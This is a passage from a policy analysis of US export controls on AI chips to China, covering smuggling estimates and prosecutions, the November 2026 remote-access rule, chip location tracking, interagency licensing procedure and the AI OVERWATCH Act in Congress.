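Allies also worry about depending on American permission to use AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two British academics, recounts the episode and concludes that the United States can withdraw access within days, "without regard to alliances".

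Buying chips is somewhat safer than relying on a model that runs on its developer's servers. Access to the model can be cut off overnight, but a chip already in a Polish data centre will keep working if the United States stops issuing licences. The greater risk is to future purchases, because each generation of chips is so much faster that a country unable to buy new ones for two years would fall well behind. The diffusion framework explicitly allowed BIS to revoke an operator's approval if either government ended their agreement.

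The usual reply is that allies have little choice. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. They think only a handful of states can realistically train such models themselves. Huawei could not meet demand even in China in 2026. When BIS rescinded the diffusion framework, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. A country that turned to China for chips might therefore get few of them and create new legal problems for its companies.

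Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries run models on computers they control, keep openly available models as a backup and pool resources with their neighbours. These measures reduce the damage from losing access to an American model, but the computers still need chips. They also recommend negotiating guarantees of access. A guarantee of access to chips would be worth much more if the United States agreed to limit its power to refuse a licence, but neither the diffusion framework nor the November 2026 rule limited that power.

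## Smuggling and the renting of chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't get a licence for American chips may be able to buy smuggled ones or rent computing power from a data centre in another country. Neither brings in money from the 25 percent charge, and both can provide newer chips than the January 2026 rule allows. The effect of refusing sales, or of charging for them, therefore depends on how expensive these alternatives are.

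In the earlier example, buyers want 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and 5,000 fewer for each $1,000 increase in price. Suppose that legal sellers pass the whole charge on to buyers, and that smugglers buy chips at the normal price and can deliver any number at a fixed extra cost per chip.

| Extra cost of smuggling a chip | Embargo | $7,500 charge | $10,000 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 60,000 smuggled | 62,500 sold legally, $469 million collected | 60,000 smuggled, nothing collected |
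| $15,000 | 25,000 smuggled | 62,500 sold legally, $469 million collected | 50,000 sold legally, $500 million collected |

If smuggling costs $8,000 a chip, an embargo keeps out only 2,500 more chips than the $7,500 charge does. The government also can't collect a $10,000 charge, because buyers would turn to smugglers. If smuggling costs $15,000 a chip, an embargo keeps out 37,500 more chips than the $7,500 charge does. The case for legal sales is therefore stronger when smuggling is easy, and better enforcement makes both an embargo and a high charge more effective.

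### How many chips smugglers move

The most widely cited estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security. It puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on public reports of smuggling, which reveal only part of the trade. The median is well above the roughly 80,000 licensed chips that NVIDIA sold to China in the October 2026 quarter.

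The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted NVIDIA chips reached China in the three months after the United States cut off H20 exports to China in April 2025. The B200 was the most popular. Dealers were asking about $489,000 for a server with eight B200s, roughly 50% more than the American price. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 16,000 chips if they were all B200s. This is equivalent to about 65,000 chips a year, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range.

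Ownership records don't rule out much larger numbers of smuggled chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown ones. These figures show how many chips are hard to trace, but most of those chips may be legal.

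Satellites would not find most smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on about a fifth as many chips, few enough to fit in a data centre that satellites may miss.

### Prosecutions

The sums in the main criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 come from American prosecutors, except those in the Singapore case, which come from Singapore's government.

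| Case | Hardware | Value | Outcome when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips | $390 million | Three men charged with fraud |
| California, August 2025 | H100s and other chips | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 computers stopped | $3.9 million received from China | Four people charged |
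| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s, exported or intended for export | At least $160 million | A company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| New York, March 2026 | Servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro |

Most of the cases involve false information about the buyer or destination and shipments through a third country. If each accelerator and its share of the server cost roughly $40,000, the $510 million in the New York case would represent about 13,000 chips. The Florida case involved fewer than 1,000. Prosecutors have therefore identified far fewer chips than the median estimate for 2024 alone. They may be catching only a small part of the trade, or the estimate may be too high, and the cases don't show which.

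American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing NVIDIA chips to China.

### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

A legal seller can undercut smugglers if the duty on legal sales is less than the cost of smuggling. NVIDIA has been absorbing the 25 percent duty on H200s, so the duty itself gives Chinese buyers no reason to smuggle them. Legal chips also come with a warranty and technical support, which smuggled ones usually lack.

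Legal sales of one chip do not remove the demand for a better one. In 2024 Chinese companies could buy the H20 without an export licence or a government charge, and NVIDIA's sales in China were growing quickly, yet Grunewald and Fist estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year. If China admitted H200s freely, legal sales would probably replace most smuggling of them. Smugglers would probably still supply Blackwell chips, and they would still sell to buyers that American officials refuse, such as military institutes.

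The 2026 sales are a poor test of whether licensing reduces smuggling. A mainland dealer's price for an eight-chip H200 server tripled in the year to October, even though the United States had begun licensing the chip. China was keeping most licensed chips out, so buyers without an import permit still needed an unofficial supplier. The arrests may also have made smuggling riskier and more expensive.

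### Why renting was legal

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information go abroad. A customer who rents a chip over the internet receives the results of its calculations, while the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

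A company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy H100s, even for its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one. BIS (2026) repeated the licence requirement for purchases in guidance on 31 May. The customer screening in the January 2026 rule applied only to chips exported under that rule.

Chinese companies were already renting chips abroad on a useful scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Indonesia. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the servers for about $100 million. INF Tech would be able to use chips that the United States would not license for sale to China, without smuggling them.

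### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. It does not directly prohibit renting. Instead, it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips within a foreign country for certain data centres. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the more detailed account by Morrison Foerster, a licence is necessary when:

- **Hardware:** The shipment contains accelerators or computers covered by entries 3A090 and 4A090, or related items. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered.
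- **Customer:** The data centre will directly or indirectly serve a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
- **Computing power:** The data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to such customers.
- **Knowledge:** The party making the shipment or transfer knows this. In US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

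The threshold is a fixed amount rather than a share of the data centre's capacity. It equals about 758 H200s, 333 B200s or 214 B300s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would come to almost seven times the threshold, even if each were counted at the B200's TPP. A data centre with 100,000 H200s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence.

On 758 H200s, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have taken about five months instead of two. The threshold slows a project of that size but doesn't prevent it, though it is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models.

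Data centres count together if their operators link them to share work as a single system. A company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected data centres. Training a large model that way is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate sites can run copies of a finished model quite easily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that customer checks in general have the same weakness, since a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several.

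The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Brazil starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The control still applies when an American chip is built into a foreign-made server. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals could be challenged.

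Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is a licensing requirement rather than a ban. It imposes no charge, so a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips from a provider that has a licence without anyone paying the 25 percent duty that applies to an H200 shipped to China.

Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS argues that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter greatly to a company like ByteDance, but the same accelerators can often train language models, so an operator would need to check what its customer was running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres. Telling two kinds of AI apart is harder, and researchers have not systematically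 tested the software against customers trying to mislead it.

Besides these checks, the rule puts pressure on governments to curb evasion. It includes the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries described earlier, and countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which officials had never enforced.

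### Effects on Chinese laboratories

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. The estimate is plausible, because laboratories need computing power for experiments as well as the final training run. But the estimate is for a complete loss of access, and the rule allows licences and rentals below the threshold. Moonshot might also adapt by renting Chinese chips or using its remaining ones more efficiently.

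The rule's effect will depend partly on how many licences officials grant. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026)). If officials refuse most applications, Chinese companies will have more reason to ask their government to admit H200s. The United States could then collect more from the 25 percent charge, if NVIDIA resumed shipments.

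### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote use of controlled items to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

The November rule makes the act less urgent but does not replace it. The rule rests on BIS's power over exports and transfers of chips, so it covers data centres abroad but not a Chinese company's rental of chips inside the United States, where no chip is exported. The act could cover that rental, and it would give BIS a clearer legal basis for controlling the use of chips already installed overseas.

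Cloud companies object on commercial grounds, since Chinese customers may move to Huawei and other providers outside American control. Supporters can reply that Huawei is already short of chips, so those customers would probably get less computing power.

The defence bill released on 8 December would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld. Without such a law, officials could withdraw the November rule as they withdrew earlier ones.

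### Tracking chips

The same bill would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. The idea comes from the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. His original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

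The diffusion framework suggested timed replies as one way to verify a chip's location. If a chip is meant to be in Singapore, a trusted server there sends it a message that only that chip can answer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A faster reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a slow one proves much less, because an ordinary network fault can cause it.

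The method works poorly near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a limit of 300 kilometres could not show which country a chip was in. The method also depends on the chip's identification key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else.

NVIDIA objects to compulsory controls built into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hidden access or a remote off-switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Foreign customers may well share that concern. In July, China had summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

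Supporters reply that a location check can work without an off-switch or access to the customer's data. In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional location-checking software for its customers. This makes it hard to argue that such checks are impractical, although a smuggler would not install the software. If the checks were compulsory, a chip that stopped responding would at least give officials a reason to inspect the site.

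A location check cannot detect renting, because a chip can be where its owner reported while a company in China uses it remotely. A meter inside the chip could record how much computing it did, but the operator would still have to identify the customer. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that measure its activity, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that they were designed for finding faults, not for resisting tampering. It cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

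## Who decides: officials, the president or Congress

Most of the rules on AI accelerators give officials discretion, meaning that they can lawfully either approve or refuse a sale. Two officials could apply the same rule to the same application for 10,000 H200s and lawfully reach opposite decisions. How predictable a licensing system is therefore depends on the people who run it.

The H20's legal status changed twice in 2025 while the published thresholds stayed the same. A company planning a data centre has to allow for such changes. If a chip has a 70 percent chance each year of staying available, it has a 34 percent chance of staying available for three years.

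Discretion also has advantages, since officials don't have to rewrite a rule to stop sales of a chip designed to fall just under its limit. But courts have little power to review officials' choices under ECRA, so the main checks come from other departments, the president and Congress.

### How departments settle disagreements

President Clinton set out the procedure for disputed licences in Executive Order 12981, in 1995:

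1. BIS has nine days to send an application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as having no objection.
2. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, where officials from the four departments discuss it. The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, then decides. The committee votes only on a few kinds of technology, such as commercial satellites.
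3. A department that objects to the decision has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote.
4. The next appeal goes to a board of cabinet secretaries, and the last to the president.

The order allows 90 days to settle a case or send it to the president. The procedure favours the Commerce Department, because the decision of its chair stands unless another department appeals. Only a senior political appointee can sign an appeal, so a Pentagon engineer who thinks a sale is dangerous must first persuade one to sign. Few appointees would want to after the president had publicly promised the sales.

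### The reported pressure on licensing staff

In November 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two of the three also said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report, and her article includes no reply from Kessler or his department.

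The 1995 order allows the committee's chair to overrule an objection, so doing so is not necessarily improper. It would be more serious if Kessler had settled the outcome before the other departments gave their views, or if BIS had issued licences before those departments' time to appeal ran out. Stanciuc's account does not show whether either happened. Kessler had told Congress that BIS screened buyers and refused some orders, which could be true even if he also hurried the rest.

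### Chips in the talks between Trump and Xi

The president can also use licences to bargain with other governments. When the administration announced in July 2025 that H20 sales could resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. That November, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, the United States put a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones on hold for a year, and China suspended new restrictions on rare earths in return. When Trump announced the H200 sales in December, he said he had told Xi, who had "responded positively".

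Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set chip policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the US and Chinese governments that included technology executives. She said that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table", Roll Call reported.

One argument against trading export controls away is that a deal doesn't remove the military risk that led the government to impose them. If H200s would strengthen the Chinese army, they would do so whether or not China bought more American goods in return. A trade may also encourage China to restrict more of its own exports, since doing so has won concessions before. And the American concession is harder to reverse, because China can stop shipping magnets at short notice but the United States can't take back chips that have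 already been delivered.

Defenders of bargaining can reply that export licensing has always served diplomacy. President Ford relaxed computer safeguards for China in 1976, and India treated its request for a Cray as a test of American trust. Some Chinese concessions also matter to security, since missiles and fighter aircraft contain rare-earth magnets. These precedents show that bargaining is normal, but they are weak evidence that it works. Carter won no obvious concession by cancelling the TASS computer, and he reversed his policy within a year. The Cold War bargains usually involved a few machines that inspectors could visit. If the United States does trade chips for promises, it would be safer to license them in small batches and stop if China broke its promises.

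### How Congress reviews arms sales

Some members of Congress want to review chip licences the way they review arms sales. Congress gained the power to block large arms sales in 1974, and the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gave it 30 days to consider most of them. At first the two houses could block a sale by passing a resolution that did not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a joint resolution to block a sale, and the president can veto it.

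Through 2025, Congress had never blocked an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution after removing Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate again failed to override the vetoes.

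The count of blocked sales understates Congress's influence. Opposition can change a sale without stopping it, as it did when Reagan dropped the Stingers. Administrations also usually show a planned sale to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, and have often waited when one of them objected. But this informal power depends on the president's cooperation. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with arms sales to Israel over the objection of the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

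### The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) describes the bill as applying the arms-sale system to chips.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to send Congress each proposed licence for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within that time. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution. Congress would therefore have to pass one within about 18 days to be sure of having any time to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators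 and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

The certifications required of BIS might restrict sales more than the threat of a resolution. Officials would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the Chinese military, even indirectly, that there was enough memory to meet all American demand, and that the sale would not reduce the American advantage in total computing power. Almost any large sale would fail the last requirement if officials read it literally. By the Atlantic Council's figures for mid-2025, the United States had 5.3 times as much AI computing power as China. If China bought new chips equal to 1 percent of the world total, and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to 4.9. Officials could read the requirement more loosely, but they would then regain much of the discretion the bill is meant to limit.

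The bill would also cancel existing licences for these countries. BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy on adversaries' access to chips. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could finish it quickly or take years, depending on whether it wanted to allow sales.

Sales to friendly countries would become easier. A "trusted" American company could send chips to its own data centres there without a licence. It would have to meet security standards, pass annual audits, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and limit Chinese or other adversary ownership to 10 percent.

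### Later versions and the defence bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Warren and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, introduced their own version in April 2026 (Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026)). In June, Mast offered a revised text as an amendment to the House defence bill.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
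|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips for China | Possible after notice to Congress | Banned | Banned |
| Notice for other licences | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Resolution to block a licence | Yes, with a fast procedure in the Senate | No | Yes, with no special procedure |
| Existing licences | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) gives Congress information and time but no special power to stop a sale. Mast's amendment keeps the resolution but drops the fast procedure, so opponents in the Senate could probably delay a vote until after the 30 days.

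The ban in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the ceiling in the January rule. It also covers most data-centre accelerators first marketed after 1 January 2026, down to a TPP of 4,800 or sometimes lower. If NVIDIA designed a new chip for China with a TPP of 10,000, officials would have to refuse a licence, although they could still license the faster H200. The ban would therefore prevent NVIDIA from selling another chip designed for China, as it did with the H20, unless the chip was very weak.

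In July senior senators agreed to put the Act in their defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. They also shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Democrats were blocking the Senate bill over the war with Iran, and the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

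The chip measures gained support later in the year, after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips. Officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three measures in the final bill.

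The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which appeared on 8 December, would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. They did not explain whether Congress could block a licence by resolution. McGuire told them that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House could vote that week, but on 8 December the bill still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature.

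### Objections and replies

NVIDIA and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Industry groups argued that the bills would stifle innovation and help foreign competitors, though Anthropic did not join them. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the measures out of the NDAA to avoid harming the American chip industry. China also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

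The White House had taken no public position on the bills by mid-July. In September its spokesman responded to the bills' Democratic supporters by accusing them of having let technology flow abroad under Biden. A president of either party would have a further reason to resist the bills, because a president couldn't offer to lift a ban written into law when negotiating with Xi.

Banks replied that the Act would "reinforce President Trump's policy", since officials were already refusing to allow Blackwell sales to China. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, argued that American companies should not have to wait in line behind Chinese customers. If Banks is right that the ban only confirms current policy, NVIDIA would lose no Blackwell sales today, but it would lose the chance that Trump changes his mind, as he did on the H20. That chance could be worth a lot to NVIDIA,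 and the sponsors want to remove it.

### What the Act would do to priced access

The 18-month ban would mainly ensure that priced access covers only older chips. Without it, the administration could raise the performance ceiling for licences and add a tariff band for the B200, as it did for the H200. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028. By then, Blackwell would probably be about as far behind NVIDIA's best chips as the H200 was in late 2026. The president could then extend priced access to Blackwell using the same argument, that older chips are safe to sell.

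The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the July version as writing the January rule's controls into law. But the July version would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or take up factory capacity, whereas the January rule leaves such promises to the seller. Officials may be more cautious about certifying this themselves than about accepting NVIDIA's certification. If they stopped approving H200 exports as a result, the charge would raise no money.

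The Act would do little to strengthen the charge's legal position. Neither of Mast's texts mentions a payment or changes ECRA's ban on licence fees. The duty would still depend on a presidential proclamation, which a later president could withdraw without Congress's approval. If Congress explicitly authorised the charge, that would answer the objection that the president lacks the power to impose it, but not the objection under the Export Clause.
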